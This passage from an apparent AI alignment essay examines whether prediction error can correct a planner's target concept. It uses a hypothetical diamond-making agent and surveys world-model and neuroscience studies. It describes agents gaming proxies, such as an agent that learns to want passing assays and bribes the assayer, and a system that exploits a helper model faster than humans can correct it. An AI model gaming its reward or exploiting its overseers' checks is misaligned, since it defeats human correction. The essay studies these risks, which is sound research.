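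The 2025 study also used Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. The researchers trained networks of five designs on 20 million games to predict each move from the moves before it. Each network's top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time or more. The researchers then trained one network further to output the whole board. The boards it produced often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on them frequently matched those on the real boards.

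A network can confuse two boards that allow the same moves and still predict correctly which moves are legal next, so its prediction error doesn't reveal the mistake. The confusion should eventually cause a wrong prediction, because the boards will usually allow different moves later in the game. But the network receives the full list of moves played every time and can work out the position afresh, so it may never have to keep an accurate board. The evidence is indirect, because the mistakes appeared in an output that the researchers added after the original training, and that addition may have caused some of them.

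### A model with states that don't exist

Neuroscientists record some of the neurons in a brain circuit and fit a model of the circuit's hidden state. To check the model, they infer the state from some of the recorded neurons and measure how well it predicts the activity of the rest. Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, tested whether a model that passes this check infers the hidden state correctly.

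A "teacher" system generated artificial recordings by moving between four hidden states in a nearly fixed cycle. In each state, every artificial neuron has its own probability of firing. The 400 "student" models trained on these recordings had between 4 and 15 states, and all of them predicted the held-out neurons well.

When the researchers tried to recover the teacher's hidden states from a student's, the errors varied little, and the students that predicted best had the smallest errors. When they tried to recover a student's states from the teacher's, the errors varied widely and had little to do with how well the student predicted. The students had therefore captured the true states, but many had also added states that correspond to nothing in the teacher. One student with eight states had the four-step cycle and a side branch leading into it. The states on the branch produced the same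 neural activity as real ones, so the held-out neurons gave no evidence against them.

Extra states can be a problem for a planner. Suppose the diamond agent's model uses one latent value for diamonds it sees in the morning and another for diamonds it sees in the afternoon, and correctly predicts the same observations from both. A target concept that covers only the first value leaves out every afternoon diamond, and this omission causes no prediction error.

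Dabholkar and Barak also found a way to detect the extra states. They kept each student's hidden states fixed and used only six trials to learn how the activity of additional neurons depends on them. A student with needless states has fewer observations for each state. For example, suppose a neuron fires with a probability of one half at each of two moments. A student with one state for both moments can use all 12 observations, so its estimate has a standard error of 0.14. With a separate state for each moment, a student has six observations per state and a standard error of 0.20. Among students that predicted about as well as the teacher, those with fewer spurious dynamics did better on this test.

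This is somewhat encouraging, because a harder prediction task exposed a fault that the usual one missed. But someone has to set the harder task, and it detects needless distinctions, whereas the diamond agent's usual problem is a missing distinction.

### World models whose predictions drift

Unlike the networks discussed so far, the three systems studied in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) choose actions. They are LeWorldModel, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, and the last two also train on rewards. The tasks were simple: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up and balancing a pole on a moving cart, and reaching a target with a jointed arm.

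The researchers call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions. First, the latent values it predicts for a future state must match those it produces by encoding the state that actually occurs. Second, it must encode different states differently. To test the first condition, they ran each model forward without new observations and compared its predicted latent values with its encodings of the real outcomes. They call this measure latent rollout consistency, and 100% is a perfect match. A model that encodes every scene identically would score 100%, so they also measured how well a separate small network could recover the simulator's true positions and velocities from the latent values.

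On the cart-and-pole task, models that received the true state were between 82% and 99.9% consistent after 30 steps. Models that received camera images did worse. After only ten steps, consistency was 97% for LeWorldModel, 64% for DreamerV3 and 30% for TD-MPC2.

Consistency didn't determine reward. In one version of the experiment, the models started with a single image and the true velocities. After 30 steps, TD-MPC2's consistency was only 5%, but it earned a reward of 865, close to its 878 with full access to the state. LeWorldModel's consistency was 94%, but it earned only 195. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the parts of TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 that choose actions and estimate value may compensate for a poor world model. LeWorldModel has no such parts, and swinging up the pole takes longer than 30 steps.

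These results are a reason not to infer an accurate world model from success at a single task. The drift is ordinary prediction error, because each real image could correct it. It may also exaggerate the models' faults in normal use, since the test episodes came from random actions and may have included states that a trained controller rarely visits. A consistency measure can't detect a silent error because, like LeWorldModel's loss, it compares a model's predictions only with the model's own encodings.

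You et al. proved that the true cost of a planner's chosen plan exceeds that of the best candidate by at most twice the largest gap between predicted and true cost among all the candidates. For example, if every predicted cost is within 0.1 of the true cost, the chosen plan's true cost is at most 0.2 higher than the best candidate's. The average error on held-out data does not limit that gap when some candidates lead to states outside the data.

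One study trained models built much like LeWorldModel in twelve runs, covering two tasks, two training objectives and three random starting points for each combination. The tasks were navigating between two rooms and pushing a block into position (PushT). The rank correlation between prediction loss on held-out data and success was 0.024, so the loss gave almost no indication of which model would plan better. A measure of how well the predictions matched reality in states the planner could reach had a correlation of 0.62 with success. In a single training run, the version with the lowest loss succeeded 90% of the time, while the version from one pass through the data earlier succeeded 98%.

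All of these models already predicted well, so the correlation of 0.024 doesn't mean that a much worse predictor would plan equally well. The researchers also report that choosing models by the second measure was no better than choosing them by success, and that they would need more runs to confirm some of the differences. Here too, the model's errors are ordinary mistakes about what will happen, which carrying out the plan would reveal.

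### Hallucinations and what retraining did about them

World models that generate video can produce events that look natural but would never happen. For example, after a player scores in the video game Pong, a model may show the ball jumping back into play. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of another maze. Hansen and Wang (2026) argue in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that these failures come mainly from gaps in the training data.

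Researchers trained a model with 350 million parameters on videos of 200 simulated tasks and developed three warning signals for hallucination. One signal measures how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's rank correlation with the model's prediction error had an absolute value of about 0.8.

Hansen and Wang call some hallucinations silent because nothing in the imagined video shows that anything is wrong. The real video would differ from the imagined one, so these are not silent errors in the sense used for the diamond agent. The warning signal above would also miss an error that was silent in that sense, because the signal too relies on the model's own encoder.

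Most of the networks in these studies never trained on states that a planner had chosen. Hansen and Wang's model did, as did the robot-arm models that improved after learning from their planner's false grasps. On ten unfamiliar tasks, a planner looked for the action sequences with the strongest warning signal and carried them out. The researchers then retrained the model on 50 episodes per task. For comparison, they retrained it on the same amount of data from other sources:

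| Source of new data | Prediction quality compared with repeating the last frame, in decibels | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| No movement | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Planner seeking likely errors | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert controllers | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| People playing | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All of these sources | +4.02 | 0.390 |

Data from random actions greatly improved the model's predictions, but it scored lower on planning than the model with no new data. Among the six retrained models, though, those that predicted better mostly planned better. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so the small differences may be due to chance.

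The planner's data were nearly as useful as the experts', which supports the idea that a planner can find and correct its model's mistakes. But this planner was looking for mistakes, and one looking for diamonds would go to different states. The experiment measured predictions and task scores, so it doesn't show whether any concept inside the model became more accurate.

### Good world models with misleading scores

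The diamond agent's target can be too broad even when its world model is right, and experiments with LeWorldModel show a similar fault. LeWorldModel's planner minimises the distance between the predicted final encoding and the goal's encoding. That distance determines which plans score well, as the target concept c does.

*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the planner in two simulated rooms connected by a doorway, with the start and the goal far apart. The planner reached the goal only 7.0% of the time, even though a simple linear formula could read the agent's position from the encoding almost perfectly. Position made up less than 1% of the squared distance that the planner was trying to reduce, so other features of the encoding dominated that distance.

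The researchers changed only the score, not the world model. They trained a small network on recorded journeys to estimate how many steps separate two encodings, and the planner used this estimate in place of the distance. Success rose to 96.7%. When they shuffled the step counts during training, so that the score contained no real information, success was 0%. The score trained on unshuffled counts also raised the success rate of PLDM, another world model, from 32.7% to 84.0%.

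This is the clearest evidence in these studies that an accurate world model isn't enough. The same predictions led to failure under one score and success under the other, so the predictions must already have been good enough. There is no reason to expect that more training to reduce prediction error would have changed how much weight the planner gave to position. However, the repair worked less well with walls in an unfamiliar orientation, and its benefits were less clear on PushT.

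This failure is milder than the diamond agent's in one way, because developers can see it. The agent in the two rooms visibly fails to reach its goal, while an agent that fills a tray with zirconia appears to have succeeded. The new score also gives some reason for optimism, since it was learned from ordinary recordings without anyone labelling the right plans. But learning it required a separate loss designed for the purpose, as the loss for predicting the next encoding had not been enough.

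Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, measured how the quality of such a score changes as the planner searches. For a set of plans in PushT, they ranked the plans by the model's score and by the real distance from the goal after the simulator had carried them out. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. They did this for the planner's first random plans, for the plans halfway through the search, and for the 30 best plans at the end:

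| Model | Random plans | Halfway | Best plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.403 | 0.227 | 0.036 |
| With extra training on actions | 0.536 | 0.253 | −0.011 |

Both scores separated roughly good plans from bad ones, but neither could rank the plans left at the end of the search. This is partly because the remaining plans become more alike as the search narrows, so the same error is more likely to change their order. For example, if a score can differ from the real cost by up to 0.1, it will always put plans with real costs of 1.0 and 0.5 in the right order, but it may not do so for plans with costs of 0.15 and 0.05.

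A correlation near zero among the final plans hardly matters if all of them are good. The second model in the table succeeded 92.7% of the time after one pass through the training data, compared with 49.3% for LeWorldModel, although neither could rank its best plans. The correlation would be more worrying if some of the final plans led to diamonds and others to zirconia.

Wang and colleagues also used linear formulas to estimate the state and the actions from the encodings of four models. The estimates were almost equally accurate for all four, but the models' success rates ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. A developer who checked only whether a model contained this information would have missed the difference. The results come from one training run per model, and the stage-by-stage correlations from only 15 pairs of starts and goals. With longer training, the gap in success on PushT shrank to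 less than three percentage points.

Other researchers have found faults in how planners score their options. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, note that planners often score the state at the end of a long plan but carry out only the first part before planning again. Scoring the state at the end of that first part fixed the planner on PushT and a two-room task. The plan predicted to end closest to the goal can also turn out worse than the alternatives, so Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *D-JEPA*, trained a model on the outcomes of plans an agent had carried out. Both remedies change what the planner compares, and D-JEPA also needs measured outcomes.

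### When better prediction went with better internals

Other results, some from the same studies, give more support to the argument that prediction error improves concepts. Besides orbits and Othello, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on a simple game in which a marker moves along a line of five positions. The networks saw only the moves (left, right or stay) and had to predict the next one, so keeping track of the marker helped.

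The researchers tested this by giving each position a random label, 0 or 1, and training the networks further on a few labelled examples. If a network keeps track of the marker, it should give the same label to any two sequences of moves that end at the same position. They scored this consistency from 0 (no better than an uninformative model) to 1 (perfect), and also scored how well the networks kept different positions apart. They compared each network with one of the same design that had not been trained to predict.

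Training the networks to predict raised the first score for all five designs. The transformer went from 0.27 to 0.48, and the best network, an older recurrent design called an LSTM, went from 0.46 to 0.78. The second score rose for four of the five, and the LSTM reached 0.92. The networks made these large improvements without ever receiving the marker's position.

In Othello, training on prediction made four of the five network designs more consistent about games that lead to the same board and left the transformer about the same. All five became worse at distinguishing different boards, which fits the finding that networks confuse boards with the same legal moves. But an untrained network with erratic predictions will also appear to distinguish boards, so part of the decline may only mean that the trained networks were less erratic.

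Earlier studies of Othello networks reached a more positive conclusion. Kenneth Li and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small additional network could decode the board from a trained network's internal activity. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a simple decoding method worked better when they labelled discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The network had therefore learned the board in a form that people might not have looked for. These findings are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues, because a network can represent the board without using that representation when it learns a new task.

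Pablo Lemos and colleagues (2023) did recover Newton's law of gravity from a network trained on orbital data. Unlike the transformer, their network had Newton's laws of motion built into its design. Observations of orbits can therefore be enough to find the right law if the design rules out most of the alternatives. This agrees with the theorem that a preference for simple solutions can recover hidden variables, since in both cases something besides predictive accuracy selects the right model.

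Dabholkar and Barak's student networks partly support the view that prediction error keeps internal concepts accurate. Across 400 models, better prediction was associated with more accurate recovery of the teacher's true states from the student. Those states were still present even when a student had added superfluous ones, and someone who knew what to look for could have found them.

The most direct evidence comes from Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, who varied the inputs to LeWorldModel on the cart-and-pole task. A single image shows the positions of the cart and pole but not their speeds, while three successive images give some indication of speed. In some versions, they also supplied the true velocities.

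| What the model received | Consistency after ten steps | Error in reading velocity from the latent values |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 79.4% | 130.4% |
| Three images | 96.7% | 10.2% |
| One image and the true velocities | 99.3% | 1.3% |
| Three images and the true velocities | 99.6% | 1.3% |
| The full true state | 100.0% | 0.7% |

The reading network gets an error of 100% when it learns from shuffled data, so the model with one image had no usable information about velocity. As the model's consistency increased, its latent values became far more accurate. The two measures may have improved together because both depend on what the model received, so the experiment doesn't show that reducing the prediction error alone would have had the same effect.

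In another test, the researchers gave the model the full state after scrambling it with up to three reversible layers. The scrambling lost no information, but each layer made the state harder to recover. Consistency and reward both fell as layers were added, and the model solved the task only with zero or one layer. With two layers, its latent values also gave less accurate positions. Again, the models that predicted better had more accurate internal representations.

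You et al. studied the link in the opposite direction by training models to make the true state easy to read from their latent values. This raised success rates on all four tasks by 1.2 to 7.8 percentage points, with the largest gain on the task where the original model had done worst. Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. The training required access to the true state, much as the diamond agent's concept improved when an honest jeweller told it what each stone was.

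The variables in these favourable results quickly affect what the network observes. A pole's velocity changes the next image, and the marker's position determines which moves are legal. A network that gets them wrong soon makes a wrong prediction, as premise 2 requires. None of the experiments included a hidden property like the composition of a stone seen through a coarse camera.

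## Whether an error signal repairs the concept the planner aims at

Suppose an assay reveals the hidden difference between a furnace stone and a diamond. The agent's world model takes the stone for a diamond and gives it a 99% chance of passing, but it fails. Premises 1 and 2 hold, because the planner had the stone made and the mistake caused a wrong prediction. Premise 3, that training then repairs the target concept, can still fail, because training only has to make such failures less surprising, and it can do that without changing the target concept.

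### Four ways to absorb a failed assay

| Change to the model | What the model then expects | Does the planner still aim for zirconia? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow "diamond" to exclude such stones | Stones of this kind fail | No |
| Add a concept, "lookalike", and leave the target covering both kinds | Lookalikes fail | Yes |
| Revise the model of the assay | Some real diamonds fail too | Yes |
| Record an exception for this batch or furnace | Stones from there fail | Yes |

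Further assays can count against some of these changes. If the assay often failed real diamonds, some mined stones would fail, and they don't. An exception for one batch doesn't explain why the next batch also fails. But an exception for the whole furnace may last indefinitely if the furnace makes only zirconia and the agent has no other source of it.

A model that classes zirconia as diamond can correct its predictions by narrowing "diamond" to exclude zirconia or by adding a separate "lookalike" concept. Either change separates the two kinds of stone and yields the same predictions for each, so no assay can distinguish the resulting models. They differ only in whether the target function c covers zirconia. Once the model has a separate value for lookalikes, its predictions need not depend on c, so c can still cover zirconia without causing prediction error.

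Adding the new concept therefore changes the agent's mistake from misidentifying stones to pursuing a target that is too broad. Before the assay, the agent made zirconia because it took the stones for diamonds. Afterwards, it correctly represents them as lookalikes and predicts that they will fail, but it keeps making them because they still score as diamonds. The prediction error was the only signal that could have corrected the target, and it has disappeared.

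### Which assumption takes the blame

Philosophers of science have studied this difficulty for more than a century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation, because a prediction always depends on other assumptions, such as how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is wrong, but the failure doesn't identify which.

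W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all beliefs. Suppose you believe there are brick houses on Elm Street, go to look, and see none. You could give up the belief, but you could also decide that you are on the wrong street or don't know what brick looks like. Philosophers call the general claim the Duhem–Quine thesis.

Astronomers explained errors in the predicted orbits of two planets the same way, and were right only once. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and proposed an unknown planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury's orbit didn't fit either, and several observers reported seeing it. But Vulcan doesn't exist. The error was in Newton's theory, and general relativity eventually explained Mercury's orbit.

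Probability theory gives a way to divide the blame. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens. Let h be the hypothesis that the stone is a diamond and a the assumption that the assay is reliable. The failed assay rules out the combination of the two. If every other combination would have led to a failure, then the probability of h falls to

P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h)).

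If h and a are independent beforehand, the same formula with their roles exchanged gives the new probability of a. The results depend heavily on the starting values:

| Stone is a diamond, before | Assay is reliable, before | Stone is a diamond, after | Assay is reliable, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 66% | 31% |
| 95% | 99% | 16% | 83% |
| 99% | 90% | 91% | 8% |

In the last row, the agent remains confident about the stone and concludes that the assay is almost certainly faulty. Gershman stresses that resisting the evidence in this way is rational and doesn't require motivated reasoning. This resistance also complicates the optimist's point that a useful concept is used in many predictions. After thousands of successes, the belief that clear, brilliant stones are diamonds is so well supported that a surprise is more likely to count against something else.

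More evidence can overcome this resistance. If a second assayer, whose reliability doesn't depend on the first one's, also fails the stone, the 91% drops to 50%, and a third such failure brings it to 9%. So an agent with several independent tests should eventually stop blaming the assay. But h is only a claim about what the stone is, so an agent can become certain that the stone is zirconia while its target still covers zirconia.

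### What simplicity can and can't select

Quine thought people choose among possible repairs by preferring simple theories and by changing as little as they can, starting with their least central beliefs. For the diamond agent, these preferences can conflict. On the first day, adding an exception for one batch is a tiny change. After fifty batches, the agent has fifty exceptions, which a single distinction between diamond and zirconia could replace.

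Shared structure also favours learning a single distinction between the two kinds of stone. Separating them corrects every prediction that depends on the kind of stone, whereas revising the model of the assay corrects only predictions of assay results. Zhang and colleagues analysed this saving from shared representations.

All this favours a world model that recognises zirconia, but it gives little reason to expect a narrower target, because narrowing "diamond" and adding "lookalike" require the same distinction. If c is a separate part of the network, adding "lookalike" and leaving c alone is the smaller change.

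People also seem inclined to explain surprises by adding an assumption. In one experiment Gershman describes, four-year-olds saw a cause that worked only some of the time and inferred that a hidden cause was blocking it.

Experiments on fear in rats address the choice more directly. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone comes before a shock, and then the shocks stop. The rat might revise the old association, or it might form a new memory and keep the old one. *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017) proposes a model in which prediction error adjusts existing associations but can also indicate a new hidden cause, in which case the rat forms a new memory and the old association survives.

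Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, tested this by varying how abruptly the shocks ended. They first paired a tone with a shock of 0.8 milliamps. Over the next three days, one group of rats heard the tone alone, while another heard it with shocks of 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1 milliamps. All the rats then heard the tone alone in further sessions, and by the end the two groups froze about equally often. Two weeks later, the rats that had received the weakening shocks froze less than the others. The difference held when the researchers pooled the 93 rats from these two conditions across six experiments.

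The same weak shocks in a scrambled order did not have this benefit, nor did a sudden drop to 0.1 milliamps. When the shocks weakened in a different setting from the original training, the gradual procedure did worse than the abrupt one. The researchers conclude that a series of small errors updates an old memory, whereas a large error or a change of setting leads the rat to store a new one. An earlier study, *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, found a similar benefit from making the shocks gradually rarer.

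If the diamond agent learned as these rats seem to, its failed assay would do little to correct the old concept. The assay produces a large error about a stone from an unusual place, so the agent would probably form a new category and leave "diamond" as it was. The comparison is loose, however. Researchers infer the rats' memory states from how often they freeze, and *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* describes a kind of forgetting that models of hidden causes don't explain. Gradient descent also has no built-in rule for starting a new category after a large error.

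### Separate signals for beliefs and desires

So far, one error signal has trained the whole system. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, expects future AI to have two, like the brain. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which learns from scratch and makes up more than 90% of the brain, and a Steering Subsystem, which he says contains the innate circuits that produce rewards such as pleasure and pain.

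One learning algorithm improves the world model by comparing predictions with what happens. For example, when you hear that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, you gain a belief and your desires stay the same. Another algorithm shapes desires to match the rewards the agent receives, as when you try a new activity, enjoy it, and come to want to do it again.

On this account, when a stone fails an assay, the agent updates its beliefs about the stone. The result changes the agent's desire for such stones only if it also affects reward. If reward comes from a circuit that responds to sparkle, the algorithm that updates desires will keep strengthening the desire for zirconia even after the algorithm that updates beliefs has classified it correctly.

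A new belief can still change what the agent does. If the agent wants diamonds only for the money, the planner stops making zirconia once its model predicts that buyers will reject it, and nobody has to correct the goal. This is a strong point for the optimist when the agent can reliably observe its final goal. The difficulty remains for an agent that wants "diamond present" for its own sake.

In 2025 Byrnes described two opposite dangers in shaping an AI's desires. One is that if shaping goes on too long, the desires fit the reward signal too closely, including its mistakes. An agent rewarded when a stone passes the assay could learn to want passing results, and so submit the same good diamond every week or bribe the assayer.

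The shaping can also stop too soon. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), Byrnes proposes that developers find a concept such as "human flourishing" in the world model, make it strongly desirable, and then prevent other desires from competing with it. He considers Wentworth's plan to retarget the search similar. Freezing the desire stops the agent from learning to want passing assay results, but it also stops the assay from correcting the target.

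Byrnes considers this the main danger of too little shaping. He thinks concepts are loose bundles of associations that change as the agent learns, so a desire attached to one may come to favour things its designers never intended. This has made him more pessimistic about his 2023 plan.

Updating desires selectively is a possible compromise. Byrnes suggests that human compassion depends on a learned detector of other people, which learns only when someone is physically present. The detector keeps working at other times, so people can care about an absent friend without gradually unlearning that care. The diamond agent could likewise retrain its target only on assayed stones. This could repair the concept if the assays are sound, but it requires using the assay result as a label, much like the honest jeweller's verdict, because prediction error alone would not repair the concept.

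### When the model under a goal changes

A goal that refers to a concept has to keep its meaning when the agent's model changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) defines an agent's ontology as the model of the environment it uses to predict and plan. If the goal assigns a value to each state in the old ontology, it may be undefined for states in a new one. The agent then faces an ontological crisis, which it must resolve before it can plan.

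For example, an agent might have to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it also needs a new way to work out whether it has achieved its goal.

De Blanc proposes translating new states into old ones. A map φ gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over old states, and the value of the new state is the average value of the old states under that distribution. A second map goes in the other direction. The agent chooses both maps to minimise a sum of KL divergences, so that each model simulates the other's predictions about actions and sensor readings as closely as possible.

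In his example, an agent models a corridor as four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can observe only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that there are five positions. In the best of ten runs of a search for good maps, φ matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old positions nearest to it. The translated goal was still to stand at the right end.

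The method keeps the original goal, which can be a disadvantage when the old concept was wrong. Suppose the diamond agent's old model had two categories, "clear stone" and "gravel", and its goal was to have clear stones. Its new model divides clear stones into diamond and zirconia. Zirconia nearly always looks like "clear stone" and never like "gravel", so a map that matches sensor readings sends both diamond and zirconia to "clear stone". The translated goal then values zirconia as much as diamond.

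De Blanc regards his method as ad hoc and too demanding for large ontologies. He also considers defining goals by sensor readings. Such goals would still apply after any change of model, but he finds them unsatisfactory because the readings are only a proxy for what the designers want to happen in the world.

A planner with no translation step would apply its old function c to the new latent values, so its target would depend on how training had reused the old ones. If diamonds kept the old value and zirconia received a new one that c ignored, the target would be correct, but only by luck. If zirconia kept the old value and diamonds received the new one, the planner would start to ignore diamonds. Prediction loss is the same in both cases, as it is under any recoding of the latent values. Training may even reach the wrong outcome more easily, because after weeks of furnace work diamonds are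 rarer than zirconia in the recent data, and giving them the new value changes fewer predictions.

A capable agent might instead choose the translation for itself. *Plan for mediocre alignment* argues that such an agent would judge a proposed redefinition by its current values. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't make themselves believe that "the moon" is a paper circle on the ceiling, because this would do nothing for the moon. The agent would likewise resist an absurd redefinition of "diamond". But if it also values zirconia, it would see a definition that excludes zirconia as the loss of a hundred good stones a week.

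### A goal that shares the model's variable

The optimist's stronger argument is that the planner could aim at the same latent variable the model uses to make predictions, instead of a separate target that would have to follow the model. Any correction to that variable would then also correct the goal.

A simple model of the assay shows when this works. Let q be the latent variable for "diamond", and suppose that the model predicts

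log-odds of passing = u × q + b + e.

Here u is the weight that the prediction gives to q, b is the general leniency of the assay, and e is an adjustment that applies only to furnace stones. A 99% chance of passing corresponds to log-odds of about 4.6. After a failure, gradient descent can lower all four quantities. Later, when mined diamonds pass, training pushes u and b back up, but e stays low because it has no effect on mined stones. A lower q for furnace stones can also last, as long as the model has information, such as their weight, that distinguishes them from mined stones.

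If the planner's target is q itself, the part of the correction that goes through q also repairs the goal, while the part that goes through e leaves the goal unchanged. If the model had neither e nor any other route around q, it could predict that mined stones pass and furnace stones fail only if q differed between the two. Premise 3 would then follow from the model's design.

The planner would have to read the current value of q, not a copy saved earlier in training. Every prediction that depends on the kind of stone would have to go through q, and training could not be allowed to add another variable that carried the difference. If q later split into several variables, the goal would need a rule for which to use. An ordinary large network has many routes from its inputs to its predictions, so this design would need deliberate restrictions, which could make the model worse at prediction.

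LeWorldModel has part of this design because it uses the same encoder for its predictions and for the planner's goal picture. If further training made the encoder register the reading on a scale, a goal picture that showed the weight of a tray of diamonds would no longer match an equally full tray of zirconia, and the owner would not have to revise the goal.

A goal that follows every correction could also become too narrow. The owner in this example accepts laboratory-grown diamonds, but suppose the assayer fails them because the test is for natural origin. A model in which every prediction about the stone goes through q would lower q for these stones, and the planner would stop making diamonds that the owner wants. The model should instead add "laboratory-grown" as a new concept and leave the target covering both natural and laboratory-grown diamonds. That same kind of change was wrong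 for zirconia. The prediction loss is the same in both cases because an equally confident prediction failed.

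## Whether correction keeps pace with the search for plans

Premise 4 is that training repairs each error before it causes lasting harm and before the planner finds the next one. To test this premise separately, suppose that every error in the diamond agent's concept shows up as soon as the agent acts on it, and that training then repairs the concept itself. In fact, some errors never show up. Even under these assumptions, the agent has to go through a cycle in which the planner finds a plan that scores well because of an error, the agent carries it out, the outcome reveals the error, and training corrects it. The planner then searches again with the corrected concept.

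Engineers already run cycles like this in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* and with the robot arm that relied on imagined grasps, though some exploitation remained with the arm. Whether such a cycle finishes in time depends on how many errors each correction removes and how much harm the remaining errors do in the meantime.

### A thousand kinds of false diamond

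Suppose the concept wrongly includes 1,000 kinds of stone as diamonds, and each round of the cycle takes a week. If each correction removes only the kind of stone the agent just made, removing them all takes 1,000 rounds, or about 19 years. If each correction instead removes a tenth of the remaining kinds, fewer than one is left after 66 rounds, or about 15 months.

How far corrections generalise therefore matters more than how quickly each one arrives. Even at twice the speed, the one-at-a-time schedule would still take more than nine years. If the agent learns that stones above a certain density aren't diamonds, it can rule out zirconia and many other heavy crystals at once, whereas learning that Tuesday's batch wasn't diamond rules out almost nothing else.

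*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses the same difference for attacks on AI systems. Several prompts may exploit one mechanism, so a developer who changes the mechanism stops them all. If each round tests one attack chosen at random from N, and k attacks remain unrepaired, the next discovery takes N/k rounds on average. With 1,000 unrelated attacks, finding the last one takes 1,000 rounds on average, and finding them all takes about 7,500. If the attacks form 100 families of ten, and each repair covers a whole family, the total is about 520 rounds.

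A planner goes to the errors that score highest rather than testing states at random, so it may find the last of these errors about as quickly as the first. This speeds up correction, but the agent discovers the errors by acting on them, whereas a developer who tests random stones in a laboratory risks very little.

The number of errors may also stop falling. Suppose each round of correction removes a tenth of the errors, but in each round the agent also learns new ways to use its furnace that add five more kinds of false diamond. The number of errors then levels off at about 50, because at that point each round removes five and adds five.

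Under either schedule, correction comes too late if the planner makes even one irreversible mistake. Suppose ten of the 1,000 kinds come from a process that destroys the mine. If corrections remove one kind at a time, the planner eventually tries one of those ten and destroys the mine. If corrections remove a tenth of the remaining kinds at a time, and the planner tries those that remain in random order, it has about an even chance of destroying the mine within the 66 rounds.

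FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, describes a similar race in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many alignment proposals train a main AI system with the help of another learned model, for example one that predicts which actions people would approve of. FAR.AI warns that the main system may exploit this helper faster than people can correct the helper's errors. A planner's target concept has the same role as the helper, since the search pushes towards whatever scores highly on that concept.

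The essay counts robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This standard allows attackers to divert most of a system's resources for a while, as long as they do no permanent damage and eventually run out of exploits. Premise 4 requires much the same of a planner that exploits its own concept. In 2023, FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would meet this standard before AI transformed society, a 45% chance that they would meet it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would.

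### Reversed rankings and the safe planning horizon

An optimist might hope that corrections eventually produce a world model with nothing left to exploit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to doubt this. It compares policies by their value J, the total discounted reward that each would earn on average. A learned model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

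true J(π) > true J(π′), but predicted J(π′) > predicted J(π).

The model ranks π′ above π, even though π is better. The diamond agent's model makes this mistake when it ranks the furnace above digging.

The paper proves that such a reversal is almost unavoidable when the set of policies is large. "Large" means that the set contains some policy whose probabilities of choosing each action can all change slightly, in any combination, without leaving the set. On a set like this, a model that distinguishes between policies at all avoids reversals only if it ranks every policy exactly as reality does, ties included. (The theorem sets aside tasks in which all policies are really equally good.)

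Even a small prediction error can make a worse policy look better. Let x be the share of mornings the agent spends digging, and y the share of afternoons. The true value of a policy is 3x + 2y, but the model predicts 3x + 2.1y, so it slightly overestimates the value of digging in the afternoon. If the agent raises y by 0.3 and lowers x by 0.205, the predicted value rises by 0.015 and the true value falls by 0.015.

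The general proof works similarly. Each policy has a direction of change that raises its true value fastest and a direction that raises its predicted value fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change raises the predicted value but lowers the true value. If they agree for every policy, the model ranks all policies correctly.

Restricting the planner to good policies doesn't help, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best one. Restricting it to a finite list of plans might help, but the paper leaves open which conditions would rule out a reversal there. The theorem also applies when the target is too broad. The world model may then be perfect, but the score the planner uses conflicts with the one the owner would have wanted.

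The reversal in the digging example is too small for an owner to care about. The paper therefore defines a relaxed form, in which a reversal counts only if the true gap and the predicted gap both exceed a tolerance ε. Let δ be the model's largest error about what follows any action in any state, measured from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong). If the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, no reversal exceeds the tolerance as long as the planning horizon is at most

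H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The planning horizon here is 1/(1 − γ), so a discount γ of 0.9 gives a horizon of ten steps. With ε set to 1, the most that the agent can earn in a single step, the formula gives these limits:

| Model's largest error (δ) | Safe horizon, in steps |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 101 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 2 |

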